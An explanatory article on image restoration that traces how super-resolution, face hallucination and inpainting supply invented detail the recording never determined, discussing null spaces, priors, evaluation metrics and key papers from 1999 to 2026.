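# Invented Detail in Restored Images: How a Goal Became a Failure

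## What a degraded image leaves undetermined

Image restoration software estimates what a scene looked like from a recording that is blurred, noisy, too small or missing a piece. Super-resolution turns a small image into one with more pixels and finer detail. Inpainting fills a hole in an image, given a map of where the hole is. Face hallucination is super-resolution specialised for faces, and it uses patterns learned from other people's faces to turn a small or badly degraded face into a sharp one. "Hallucination" in that name has its older meaning, the deliberate synthesis of detail that no camera recorded. The word now usually means plausible detail that is false or unsupported.

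All these tasks involve infill, which is image content an algorithm supplies where the recorded data do not determine it. How much of a restored picture is infill depends on what the recording lost.

### From the scene to the recording

A forward model describes how a scene turned into recorded data. Its usual form is

*y* = *Ax* + *n*

Here *x* is the scene, written as a list of pixel values, and *y* is the recorded data. *A* stands for whatever the camera or scanner did to the scene, such as blurring it or averaging neighbouring points, and *n* is noise, the random error of the sensor. Restoration works backwards from *y* to *x*.

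*A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (Daras, Chung and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for many kinds of damage by changing *A*. For a blurred photograph, *A* mixes each pixel with its neighbours. For inpainting, it is a mask that keeps some pixels and deletes the rest. A fast MRI scan records only some of the spatial frequencies that make up the image, and a CT scan taken from few angles lacks the X-ray projections from the other angles.

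For super-resolution, the simplest *A* is averaging. In *Hallucinating Faces*, the paper that gave the face task its name, Baker and Kanade treated each pixel of a small image as the average of the block of finer pixels it covers, plus noise. They explained that one can't simply solve the equations for the finer pixels, because the noise is unknown and there are more unknowns than equations.

Even without noise, many different originals can produce the same degraded image. Suppose a camera records only the average brightness of a block of four pixels, and that average is 100 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The four pixels could have been 100, 100, 100, 100, which is plain grey, or 0, 200, 0, 200, which is striped. No processing of the average alone can determine which patch was there. If brightness comes in whole numbers, 8,752,741 different combinations of four pixels average exactly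 100.

Subtracting the grey patch from the striped one leaves −100, +100, −100, +100, which adds up to zero. Adding this pattern to the scene changes the scene but not the recorded average. The null space of *A* is the set of all such changes. With four pixels and one average, it has three dimensions, because the changes to three pixels can take any value and the change to the fourth must bring the sum to zero.

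Any image therefore splits into a part that the data fix and a part that *A* turns to zero. For the stripes, the fixed part is the four 100s and the rest is the null-space pattern. *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model* (2022) bases a restoration method on this split. The method keeps the fixed part unchanged and fills in the other part with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step.

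A restored image has data consistency if degrading it again with the forward model gives back the recorded data. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a method for enlarging faces, measures this with a "downscaling loss", the difference between the shrunken output and the input. Where there is noise, the match need only be as close as the noise allows. The check can expose a bad restoration, but passing it does not confirm a good one, because the grey patch and the stripes both pass. So does every other image that differs from them only in the null space, as *Text-guided Explorable Image Super-resolution* (2024) describes for the noise-free case.

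Real enlargements leave far more undetermined than four pixels do. In *Hallucinating Faces*, the smallest inputs were 12 by 16 pixels and the outputs were 96 by 128. That turns 192 recorded numbers into 12,288, or 64 for each one recorded, and leaves a null space of 12,096 dimensions. Menon and colleagues enlarged images by up to 32 times in each direction, which gives 1,024 output pixels for every input pixel, and showed visibly different faces that all shrink to the same small image. In *Explorable Super Resolution*, Bahat and Michaeli (2019) built an editor that lets a user change the enlarged picture while its shrunken version stays exactly the same, and they noted that the alternatives often differ completely in meaning.

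### What other images contribute

To choose among the scenes that fit, a method needs a prior: an assumption, or something learned from other images, about which scenes are likely. Combining the prior with the recorded data gives the posterior, the probabilities of the possible scenes once the data are in. Bayes' rule does the combining:

*p*(*x* | *y*) ∝ *p*(*y* | *x*) × *p*(*x*)

The posterior probability of a scene is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would produce the data. Two scenes that differ only in the null space produce the data with the same probability, so that factor cancels when we compare them. The measurement therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, and those odds depend only on the prior.

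Suppose the four pixels come from a striped cloth, and in other photographs of such cloth they are 0, 200, 0, 200 in 60 per cent of cases and 200, 0, 200, 0 in the other 40 per cent. Both patterns average to 100, so the posterior is also 60 to 40. Plain grey is ruled out only because the prior excluded it.

In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show the same thing with real images of handwritten digits. They blurred and shrank the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12, then trained neural networks to enlarge them again, leaving every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. With noise in the data, a network restored a 4 as a clean 9. Shrinking that 9 reproduced the input to within the noise, so the wrong digit was data-consistent. A network trained without noise made no such mistake on the first 100 test images, even on digits missing from its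 training set. No two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same small image, so without noise only one of them fits. A null space therefore does harm when it, or the noise, makes two scenes that could both occur indistinguishable in the data. If the possible scenes are few enough, a prior can fill in missing pixels correctly.

Interpolation, the oldest way to enlarge an image, does not learn from examples. It computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby recorded pixels, using the same weights for a face, a hedge or a number plate. The simplest formula places a pixel of 120 halfway between pixels of 100 and 140. Interpolation assumes that brightness changes smoothly. It gives the same result every time, and that result is soft. If stripes were recorded as a run of 100s, they remain a run of 100s in the enlargement. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Limits on Super-Resolution and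 How to Break Them*, showed that the recorded pixels supply far less useful information as magnification grows, and that at large enough factors any smoothness prior makes the picture too smooth. To address this, they learned priors for particular classes of image, such as faces or text.

Learned methods take their detail from other images. Some train a network on pairs of small and large pictures to predict the large one from the small one. Others start from a general image generator and steer it towards pictures that fit the data. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongest entries mostly adapted large pre-trained generators of this kind. Entrants received 450 degraded faces, many of them old, faded or taken from the web, and returned sharp ones. With no sharp originals for comparison, the organisers scored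 how good and natural the outputs looked and used a face-recognition model to check that each output still resembled its degraded input. This check is a looser form of data consistency and has the same weakness, since it cannot detect errors in features that the input never recorded.

With a strong generator as the prior, an incorrect restoration may no longer look wrong. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) therefore distinguishes visible artefacts from realistic details that the measurement does not support.

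### Three kinds of answer

Even a perfectly known posterior describes many possible scenes, and a viewer usually wants one picture. A method can return the average of those scenes, the most probable scene, or a scene drawn at random from the posterior. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) explains that the first two are each the best answer under some rule for scoring mistakes. The average is best if the penalty is the squared error in each pixel, and the most probable scene is best if every answer except the exact truth is penalized equally.

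For the striped cloth, the average is 80, 120, 80, 120, a pattern of faint stripes that appears in neither version of the cloth. Its expected squared error is 9,600 per pixel, against 16,000 for returning the more probable pattern, so a method trained to minimize squared error will learn to return the faint stripes. Across a whole photograph, this averaging appears as blur, which is worst in hair, fabric and foliage, where the possible scenes differ most. Menon and colleagues derived the general result that the ideal output under squared error is the weighted average of all the realistic images that shrink to the input. Changing the network design cannot remove the blur as long as training still minimizes squared error.

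Dahl, Norouzi and Shlens (2017), in *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution*, illustrated the fault with a set of images in which a digit sat in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner, never both. They trained a network on squared error to predict the image, and it drew a smeared digit in both corners. Their other example is colouring a black-and-white apple. When the apples in the training set are red or green, the average colour is brown.

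In the cloth example, the most probable scene is 0, 200, 0, 200, which is perfectly sharp and avoids this blending. *Hallucinating Faces* sought an answer of this kind. Choosing the most probable scene has two drawbacks. First, the result can be unstable. *Learning from small data sets* (2023) gives a one-dimensional case in which the most probable value jumps as the measurement passes through zero, although the posterior shifts only gradually. Second, the most probable image need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that run is too unlikely to be seen in practice. Images behave similarly. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) searched diffusion models for the pictures with the highest probability density and found blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training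 data contained no cartoons.

A random draw from the posterior looks like a real scene because it has the statistics of one. For the cloth, six draws in ten show one sharp pattern and the other four show the other. *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (2021) found such draws sharper and closer to natural images than either the average or the most probable estimate, though their average error was higher. A viewer can also compare several draws to see what the data left undetermined, which a single draw can't show. If ten restored faces have the same jawline but different eyelids, the eyelids are infill.

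The comparison is only as reliable as the method that produces the draws. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested samplers on four scientific reconstruction problems with computed reference posteriors. A method could match the observations and still misstate the uncertainty or misrepresent distinct alternatives. Ten outputs may agree because the data determine the answer or because the sampler is biased toward one answer.

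Researchers have not settled on one of these answers as the goal. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running contest that this year ranked the same 31 teams twice, once for pixel accuracy and once for visual quality. The team that came fifth for visual quality came last for accuracy. Another team won both rankings, so the two aims are not entirely incompatible.

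The ambiguity remains whichever answer a method returns. Iagaru and colleagues work with the feasible set, meaning all the realistic scenes that fit the data to within the noise. Any single answer must miss at least one of the two scenes furthest apart in this set by at least half the distance between them. The two versions of the cloth differ by 200 at every pixel, so any restoration is wrong by an average of at least 100 per pixel for one of them. In *Looks Too Good To Be True*, Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) use information theory to express a similar limit as an uncertainty that remains whatever the method. Better software can approach these limits, but going below them requires a better recording or outside knowledge that correctly rules out some of the scenes.

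Infill can still be useful. Baker and Kanade wrote of their enlarged faces that "no new information has been added during resolution enhancement", but they also saw a benefit to human viewers, who would say with much more confidence whether they had seen the person before. Whether that confidence helps depends on whether the added features are right and on what the viewer does next. Iagaru and colleagues likewise hold that the boundary between a valid reconstruction and a hallucination, in the modern sense, depends on what a given application can accept. An invented eyelash does little harm in a family portrait but may do a great deal in a picture of a suspect.

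## Super-resolution and face hallucination: invented detail as the goal

Face hallucination began as a tool for surveillance, where cameras often capture faces at a tiny size because they take in a wide view from a distance. In a technical report of September 1999 and a conference paper the next year, both called *Hallucinating Faces*, Baker and Kanade proposed to supply the missing pixels from photographs of other people. They wrote that "the additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," and presented this as the method's achievement.

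### Building a face from other faces

The method needs a collection of sharp frontal faces, warped so that the eyes and the tip of the nose fall in the same places. The corner of the left eye is then at the same pixel in every photograph.

For each training face, the software builds a stack of ever smaller copies, called a pyramid. Each pixel in a copy is the average of a two-by-two block in the level below, so a face of 96 by 128 pixels has copies of 48 by 64, 24 by 32 and 12 by 16. A small face from a camera supplies only the upper levels, so the software enlarges it by estimating the missing bottom level.

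The software computes five numbers for every pixel at every level. One measures how much the pixel differs from a smoothed version of its surroundings, and the other four measure how brightness changes across and down the image. Together with the numbers for the coarser pixels above it, a pixel's numbers describe that spot on the face at several scales. The software compares each spot in the input with the same spot in every training face and picks the closest match. It then copies the matching face's fine gradients, the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels that the input was too coarse to record.

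The last step looks for the image *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖*y* − *Ax*‖² / 2σ² + ‖∇*x* − *g*‖² / 2ρ²

The left-hand term measures data consistency, and the right-hand term measures how far the gradients of the enlargement, ∇*x*, differ from the copied gradients *g*. The constants σ and ρ set the expected error in each. The sum has a single lowest point, which the software reaches by adjusting the image in small steps.

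Suppose a recorded pixel with a value of 100 covers two fine pixels, and in the matching face the right pixel is 60 levels brighter than the left. The fine pixels then become 70 and 130, because their average has to match the recorded value and the difference between them comes from somebody else's face.

The method matches each input pixel separately, so a face enlarged from 24 by 32 pixels depends on 768 choices, and neighbouring patches can come from different people. The texture-synthesis technique that Baker and Kanade adapted picks at random from a set of good matches, but their method always takes the closest one and produces a single face with no indication of the alternatives.

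### The test

Baker and Kanade used 596 photographs of 278 people, 92 women and 186 men, from FERET, a collection made for face-recognition research. They marked the eyes and nose by hand to align the faces, then averaged pixels to make the small versions. They chose 100 test images, each of a different person. For each test image, they trained on the other photographs, adding eight slightly shifted copies of each. They then enlarged the 24-by-32 version of the test image fourfold in each direction. They scored each result by its root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared difference from the original.

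The comparison method was cubic B-spline interpolation, which enlarged the same images by fitting a smooth surface through the recorded pixels. Hallucination gave the lower average error, and the gap widened as the number of training images grew. With about 5,000 training images, including shifted copies, hallucination almost never did worse than the spline on a test face.

Hallucination outperformed the spline only on faces. The two methods differed little on random images. On 50 miscellaneous pictures, mostly outdoor scenes, hallucination did worse, which makes sense because it can only copy gradients from faces, whatever the picture shows.

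They also tried faces of 12 by 16 pixels, giving the software three slightly shifted copies of each, as a video might. They drew attention to the eyebrows and lips in the results, which were recovered "even though there is little evidence for them in the input". They meant this as praise in 2000, though today it would read as a warning. The measurements gave the praise some support, since pictures with borrowed detail were on average closer to the real face than smooth ones were.

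The test conditions were favorable, however. Every face looked straight at the camera, and someone had aligned each one by hand. The small images were good photographs scaled down, and when Baker and Kanade added noise with a standard deviation of 16 grey levels, performance fell quickly. They also do not say in the paper whether they removed other photographs of the test person from the training set. FERET supplied about two photographs per person, and a second picture of the same face would be an unusually good source of detail.

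### More confidence from the same information

Baker and Kanade wrote that face-recognition software could in theory work as well on the small image as on the large one, because the enlargement adds no information. In practice, they expected it to help programmers, who would no longer have to deal with the complications of low resolution, and human viewers, who would be "much more confident" about whether they knew the face.

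They predicted this but did not test it with viewers. The prediction concerns confidence, which can rise even if accuracy does not. Accuracy may rise too if human eyes make poor use of a coarse grid of pixels, because a sharper picture could make the recorded evidence easier to read. But viewers cannot tell recorded detail from borrowed detail, and both make the picture seem clearer.

Suppose a witness who sees the small image picks the right person six times in ten and claims to be 60 per cent sure. If the enlarged face raises the witness's claimed certainty to 90 per cent without improving accuracy, the witness becomes less useful to an investigator. This matters a great deal in surveillance, because the person on camera is usually unknown and the investigator has no original to check the enlarged face against.

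Baker and Kanade also pointed out that their method involves a form of recognition, because it matches the input at each point to the most similar training face. In the extreme case, they wrote, software could recognise the whole person and then retrieve a good photograph from a database. The enlargement would be flawless if the recognition was right, but would show a different person if it was wrong. A witness who then recognised the face would only be confirming the software's guess.

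Later evidence on recognition is mixed. Wang and Tang (2005), who also had video surveillance in mind, represented a small face as a weighted blend of small training faces, then applied the same weights to the sharp versions of those faces. They reported that the results were very helpful for recognition. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (2018) tested super-resolution on faces from real surveillance cameras and found that it often made automatic recognition slightly worse. It helped more on web photographs that the researchers had shrunk. One reason they gave is that the enlarging networks had learned from web faces, which differ from surveillance faces. The study tested software, not the prediction about witnesses, but its results are evidence against assuming that gains on shrunken portraits carry over to security cameras.

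### Why smoothness was not enough

Baker and Kanade found that super-resolution is limited because the recorded pixels constrain an enlargement less and less as magnification grows. They proposed hallucination in response.

Part of the reason is that each fine pixel counts for less when a recorded pixel averages a larger block. If one fine pixel brightens by 64 levels, the average rises by 16 levels in a two-by-two block, by 1 in an eight-by-eight block, and by a quarter of a level in a 16-by-16 block. A camera that stores whole numbers will usually round away that last change.

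More pictures of the same scene help only up to a point. If the camera moves slightly between frames, each frame averages over slightly different blocks and so adds new equations. But if the scene has stripes that alternate between 0 and 200 from one pixel to the next, a block two pixels wide covers equal amounts of dark and bright wherever it falls. The camera always records 100, so no number of shifted frames will reveal the stripes. Blocks eight pixels wide also hide patterns that repeat every four or eight pixels, so more of the scene disappears as the blocks grow.

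A smoothness prior fills that gap with the flattest image that fits the input. It penalises the changes in brightness between the stripes, so the result is plain grey. At high magnification, the same happens to every fine texture in the image. Baker and Kanade noted in the 2002 version of the paper that no number of extra input images fixes this.

They coined "recogstruction" for their mixture of recognition and reconstruction. On faces and printed Roman text, it produced sharper pictures and lower pixel error than the reconstruction methods. Before long, sharper pictures no longer came with lower pixel error.

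### Fooling the viewer

By 2017 neural networks had replaced earlier methods for this task, and Dahl and colleagues used one on an extreme case, enlarging faces from 8 by 8 pixels to 32 by 32. At such magnifications, they wrote, the challenge shifts from recovering details to "synthesizing plausible novel details de novo". They compared their network to a sketch artist who knows how faces vary and can draw believable hair and skin.

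The network draws the image one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it computes a probability for every possible brightness, given the small image and the pixels already drawn, and picks a brightness at random according to those probabilities. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the true large image. Because each choice depends on earlier ones, the network can draw one version of an edge instead of blending several.

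In early versions, the network largely ignored the small image it was supposed to enlarge, because it could predict each fine pixel so well from its neighbours. Dahl and colleagues split the model into a part that follows the pixels already drawn and a part that reads the small image, and added a second training objective to make the latter useful. When shrunk again, the finished faces matched the inputs far more closely than those from a rival generative method.

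To judge the output, they showed online workers a real photograph and an enlargement for one second and asked, "Which image, would you guess, is from a camera?" Workers who could not tell the two apart would choose the enlargement half the time. They chose the enlarged faces 11.0 per cent of the time and the enlarged bedrooms 27.9 per cent. For enlargements made by a network trained on squared error, the figures were 4.0 and 2.1 per cent.

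The usual accuracy score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), hardly reflected the difference. PSNR restates the mean squared error in decibels, so 3 decibels more means about half the error. On bedrooms, plain interpolation scored 28.94 and the new network 28.93. Dahl and colleagues concluded that such scores fail when a method has to synthesise new detail. That criticism is fair, but in the test that replaced PSNR, nobody asked the workers whether the face belonged to the right person, so an enlargement could win with a stranger's features.

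Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016), in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, built the viewer's judgement into training. Their system, SRGAN, has two networks. The generator enlarges pictures fourfold in each direction, and the discriminator learns to tell these enlargements from original photographs. One part of the training objective rewards the generator for output that the discriminator classifies as a photograph, whether or not the detail matches the particular scene.

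A second part keeps the output similar to the original. It compares the responses the two images produce deep inside VGG, a network trained to recognise objects, rather than their pixels. Two patches of grass with different blades can produce similar responses, so the generator can draw blades that aren't in the original.

Ledig and colleagues asked 26 people to rate images from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They also trained a version of their network on squared error alone, and this version set a record for accuracy. The scores on 100 test photographs were as follows.

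| Version of the image | Average rating | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation | 1.47 | 25.94 |
| Network trained on squared error | 2.29 | 27.58 |
| SRGAN | 3.56 | 25.16 |
| Original photograph | 4.46 | – |

People much preferred SRGAN's images to those of the more accurate network, although SRGAN's squared error was roughly 75 per cent higher. In 2000, invented detail had beaten spline interpolation by coming closer to the original image. SRGAN was less accurate than interpolation, but it counted as a success because people liked its images.

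Its designers wrote that the right objective depends on the application, and that methods that hallucinate finer detail "might be less suited for medical applications or surveillance". Baker and Kanade, however, had proposed hallucination for surveillance.

### Faces from a face generator

SRGAN learned to add texture to any photograph. Later face restorers could draw on a network that already produced whole faces. *Towards Real-World Blind Face Restoration with Generative Facial Prior* (2021) describes GFP-GAN, which Wang, Li and colleagues developed at Tencent. GFP-GAN uses StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a convincing portrait of someone who does not exist.

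A first network cleans up the damaged face and produces a list of numbers that leads StyleGAN2 to a similar face, along with a set of maps that record what the input shows at each location. As StyleGAN2 builds its face, the system uses these maps to scale and shift some of the generator's internal signals, which pulls the result towards the input, and leaves the rest unchanged. Wang and colleagues say this split balances fidelity, which comes from the adjusted signals, with the realism that the unchanged ones provide.

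The training objective combines several goals:

- closeness to the original, in pixels and in VGG responses
- realism of the whole face, judged by a discriminator
- realism of the left eye, the right eye and the mouth, each with a discriminator of its own
- identity, measured as the distance between the restored and original faces according to ArcFace, a face-recognition network

Wang and colleagues trained the system on 70,000 good portraits that they had blurred, shrunk, compressed and made noisy by computer.

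Wang and colleagues evaluated GFP-GAN with computed scores and side-by-side pictures, without a panel of raters. On 3,000 artificially damaged celebrity portraits, it scored better than every rival on realism. Its FID, which measures how far the statistics of a set of images lie from those of real photographs, was 42.62, better than the undamaged originals' 43.43. Wang and colleagues warned against concluding that the restorations were better than the originals, since such scores match human opinion only roughly. The restored faces had a PSNR of 25.08 and the damaged inputs 25.35, so by this measure restoration moved the pictures slightly further from the originals.

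Restoration brought faces closer to their true identity as measured by ArcFace, which expresses the difference between two faces as an angle. The angle to the true face fell from 47.9 degrees to 34.6. This is better evidence of accuracy than realism is, but ArcFace had also supplied part of the training objective, so the system was trained partly on the measure used to test it. Removing the pretrained face generator raised the angle only to 35.0 degrees but worsened FID from 42.62 to 48.47. In this test, the generator mostly improved realism and did little for identity.

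Wang and colleagues had no originals for the real damaged photographs, and their numerical scores for these measured only realism. On two of their three sets of real photographs, the older face enlarger PULSE scored a better FID than GFP-GAN, although they noted that it failed to preserve the person's identity. They also reported that GFP-GAN could give the wrong skin colour when restoring a black-and-white photograph, because the input contains too little colour information.

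### What current systems optimise

The leading generative methods now use diffusion models, often adapted from large text-to-image models. *RefReward-SR* (2026) traces the field from methods that minimize pixel error, through GANs, to diffusion models, and objects that all of them still learn to match the original photographs. It argues that this limits the results because some originals are of poor quality, and that training should aim directly at what people prefer.

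Contest rules show how far the target has moved. *The First Challenge on Mobile Real-World Image Super-Resolution at NTIRE 2026* (2026) defines perceptual quality as a sum of six automatic scores:

(1 − LPIPS) + (1 − DISTS) + CLIP-IQA + MANIQA + MUSIQ/100 + max(0, (10 − NIQE)/10)

LPIPS and DISTS compare a neural network's responses to the output and to the original. The other four of the six terms score the output without comparing it to the original, so a sharp, natural-looking detail can raise them whether or not it was in the scene.

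The same formula reproduces the perceptual scores in the larger fourfold contest that Chen and colleagues describe. The winner scored 4.785 and the runner-up 4.767, a difference of less than half a per cent. Their PSNRs were 33.73 and 25.61, so the runner-up's squared error was roughly six times as large. Yet the runner-up did better on the four terms that don't use the original. The perceptual score therefore gives a team little reason to pursue accuracy as well.

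Several systems from 2026 go further and train on such scores by reinforcement learning. The model produces restorations, an automatic judge grades them, and training makes highly graded ones more likely. *GDPO-SR* (2026) generates several versions of each picture and grades them with a formula that balances fidelity and appearance differently in smooth and textured regions. The paper describes the formula as a hand-made rule of thumb and calls for a reward closer to human perception. *OARS* (2026) uses a model that handles both images and language as the judge. Its last stage of training uses real damaged photographs that have no originals, so only the judge's grade guides the training.

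That solves a practical problem, because nobody has a sharp original of an old or distant photograph. But without an original, nothing can show that an invented detail is wrong. According to *Bird-SR* (2026), a model without originals that is optimised too hard for its reward can produce artefacts that raise the score but look implausible to people. *Hallucination Score* (2025) points to a less visible failure, since a judge that sees only the output will not detect invented details if they are well drawn.

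## Inpainting: filling a gap so that it passes unnoticed

When software enlarges a small face, each recorded pixel still fixes the average of the finer pixels it covers. Inpainting has no such constraint inside the gap, because the camera recorded nothing there or the user deleted what it recorded. A black patch, a brick wall and a stranger's face therefore all fit the data equally well.

In a grey picture with a gap of 100 by 100 pixels, the null space consists of the 10,000 missing pixels, each of which can take any value. Every filling therefore passes the data-consistency check, which can only show whether the software changed pixels outside the gap.

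The surroundings still matter, but only through the prior. If a fence reaches both sides of a gap, it probably continues across, because fences usually do. The earliest methods used simple rules about lines and textures as priors, while later ones drew on millions of photographs.

### Continuing lines and copying texture

In *Image inpainting*, Bertalmio, Sapiro and colleagues (2000) took the word "inpainting" from art restoration and tried to reproduce the basic techniques of professional restorers. The user marks the damaged region, and the software extends the lines of equal brightness that reach its border, such as those along the edge of a roof. It works inwards in many small steps, and brightness spreads into the gap much as heat spreads through metal.

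This spreading works for scratches, speckles and overlaid lettering, but it leaves a blur in a wide gap. Bertalmio and colleagues had used it to erase the thin cord from a photograph of a bungee jumper. Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama tried to erase the whole jumper with it, who filled 12 per cent of the picture, and got a smear with no texture (*Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting*, 2004).

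Texture needs a different rule. *Texture Synthesis by Non-parametric Sampling* (Efros and Leung, 1999) adapted an idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had described how to produce English-sounding text by choosing each letter according to the letters before it. The method takes a square window around a missing pixel and searches the rest of the image for windows that match the known pixels in it. It picks one of the close matches at random and copies that window's centre pixel into the gap. The gap fills from the border inwards, and each copied pixel helps to determine the next.

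The user sets only the width of the window. For a picture of evenly spaced rings, a 5-pixel window produced fragments of curves, an 11-pixel window produced whole rings scattered at random, and a 23-pixel window produced whole rings with nearly the original spacing. Mistakes could also build on one another. Efros and Leung reported that the process sometimes started "growing garbage" or copied a piece of the sample verbatim.

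Criminisi and colleagues copied whole patches, by default 9 by 9 pixels, and showed that the order of copying matters. If software fills a gap in layers from the outside, sky and sea grow inwards at the same speed and the horizon bends. Their method therefore gives each patch on the border of the gap a priority:

*P* = *C* × *D*

*D* is high where a strong line runs into the gap, so the horizon is filled in first and stays straight. *C* is a confidence value that starts at 1 for original pixels and 0 for missing ones. Each newly copied pixel gets the average confidence of its patch. If 45 of the 81 pixels in a patch are original and the rest are missing, the new pixels get 45/81, or 0.56. If a later patch has only 45 of these copied pixels to rely on, its new pixels get 0.31. Confidence therefore falls towards the middle of a gap, where, as Criminisi and colleagues noted, the colours are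 less certain. But *C* only measures how much original picture lay nearby, not the probability that a pixel is right, and the finished image does not show the confidence values.

They wrote approvingly that the algorithm "effectively hallucinates new colour values". In one demonstration they cut a hole in a photograph of a typewritten page, and the software filled it with letter shapes. They said the new text made little sense but looked plausible, and counted this as correct behaviour.

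### Borrowing from millions of photographs

A method that copies from the same picture can't supply a missing roof if the picture contains no other roof. In *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, Hays and Efros (2007) searched about 2.3 million photographs from Flickr for a replacement for the missing part.

A picture from elsewhere may match the edges of a gap and still make no sense there, such as ducks swimming on a pavement. To reduce this risk, the software first finds the 200 photographs whose scenes are most similar to the damaged picture. It compares them by their rough colours and by the strength and direction of their edges on a four-by-four grid. It then slides each match over the gap at three sizes to find the best fit with the surrounding 80 pixels. Finally, it cuts out a piece along the least visible seam, blends it in and offers the user the 20 best results. The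 first trials, with ten thousand photographs, were discouraging, but the results improved greatly with a million.

The seam may run outside the gap, so the software can discard recorded pixels to hide the seam. The penalty for discarding a pixel increases with its distance from the gap. A result that replaces recorded pixels fails even the weak consistency check that inpainting allows.

Hays and Efros tested their method on 51 pictures with large gaps, averaging 56,000 pixels, or roughly a ninth of the image. They used three versions of each picture: the untouched photograph, their own completion and a completion made with the method of Criminisi and colleagues. Twenty people each saw 17 pictures of each type, never two versions of the same picture, and judged whether each was real or manipulated. The participants knew that some pictures were real but not how many. They also knew that they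 were being timed, but were told to put accuracy before speed.

| Version | Judged real, with unlimited time | Marked as fake within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | 87% | 3% |
| Filled from other photographs | 37% | 34% |
| Filled with patches from the same photograph | 10% | 69% |

Hays and Efros argued that if people looking for fakes can't identify one in ten seconds, a casual viewer is unlikely to notice anything wrong. This is reasonable, but given enough time, the participants rejected 63 per cent of the new completions. They also rejected 13 per cent of the genuine photographs, so even perfect completions would not all have been accepted as real.

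The study did not measure whether a filled region resembled the original. In one example, the software replaced the scaffolding on a cathedral with a piece from another photograph of the same cathedral. Hays and Efros treated this as a lucky accident, because finding the true scene was not their goal.

### Networks that fill gaps

A trained neural network can fill a gap without searching a photo collection. In *Context Encoders* (2016), Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues hid parts of photographs and trained a network to predict them from the rest. The hidden part is the correct answer, so nobody has to label the photographs. Training with squared error alone gave the usual blur, so they added a discriminator, like the one in SRGAN, to push the network towards one sharp possibility.

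They had to withhold the gap's location from the discriminator. When it had the location, it detected the filled region so easily from the discontinuity at the border that training failed.

On held-out views of Paris streets, the network's average pixel error was 10.33 per cent, against 19.92 per cent for pasting in the closest match from other photographs. Pathak and colleagues also compared it with Content-Aware Fill, a patch-based tool already in Adobe Photoshop. The network was better at filling gaps that needed a recognisable object and slightly worse at filling those that needed plain texture.

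Most newer methods fill the gap with a diffusion model, guided by the surrounding image and often by a typed description. Adobe added such a tool, Generative Fill, to Photoshop in 2023, and Google's Magic Eraser and Apple's Clean Up let people remove objects from pictures on their phones.

Some tools no longer need the user to outline the object to be removed. *ClickRemoval* (Zhang and Zhuang, 2026) describes an open-source program in which the user clicks on the object instead. The program finds the object's extent by using the diffusion model's internal links between similar parts of the picture. It then blocks the object's influence while the model redraws the area, so that the new content comes from the background. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. In a test with 25 non-experts and 50 pictures, the program received 41.89 per cent of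 the votes at that size, and the best rival received 39.18 per cent. The participants chose the result with the best visual quality and most effective removal, so the vote did not measure whether the new background was the real one.

### The observer who does not notice

Bertalmio and colleagues (2000) described inpainting as changing an image "in an undetectable form". Bugeau and colleagues (2010), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Image Inpainting*, called for changes "not detectable by an ordinary observer". Some art restorers instead keep their repairs visible at close range.

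By this criterion, success depends on the viewer as well as the picture. A completion may pass at a glance but fail after a minute, or fail at once if the viewer is told where the gap was, as the discriminator was. The criterion also doesn't require the completion to match what was really in the gap.

In a thin scratch, a filling that goes unnoticed is usually close to the original. If the pixels on either side have values of 100 and 104, a value of 102 will probably be both invisible and nearly right, while a badly wrong value would stand out. As the gap widens, more false fillings become convincing. The filling in the typewritten page has a texture that looks right at a glance, but it restores none of the missing words.

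### Repairing a scratch and removing a person

From the start, researchers used the same algorithms to repair damaged photographs and to remove unwanted objects from them. Repairing a scratch is an attempt to recover what it covered, so a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it. Removing a passer-by deliberately changes the scene that the camera recorded. Hays and Efros drew a similar distinction between recovering the data that should have been in a gap and inventing data that could have been there.

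The software receives a picture and a mask whether the user wants to repair the image or remove an object, and neither input indicates which. Training a model to restore hidden regions favours repair. If the mask covers a whole dog on a lawn, the correct answer during training is the dog, but a user who wants the dog removed needs grass. *Structural inpainting* (2018) therefore describes this kind of training as a good stand-in for inpainting as long as the hidden region usually doesn't enclose a complete object. The conflict still causes errors. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) reports that inpainting models asked to remove an object often draw a new one in the gap or rebuild the old one from the outline of the mask.

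The same conflict affects scoring. Suppose the task is to remove a person from a photograph, and the person's coat has a brightness of 200 while the wall behind it has a brightness of 100. If the original photograph is the reference, a program that leaves the coat in place has no error, and one that restores the wall perfectly is wrong by 100 at every pixel of the coat. An undamaged original is the right reference for repairing a scratch, but using it to score removal ranks the worse program higher.

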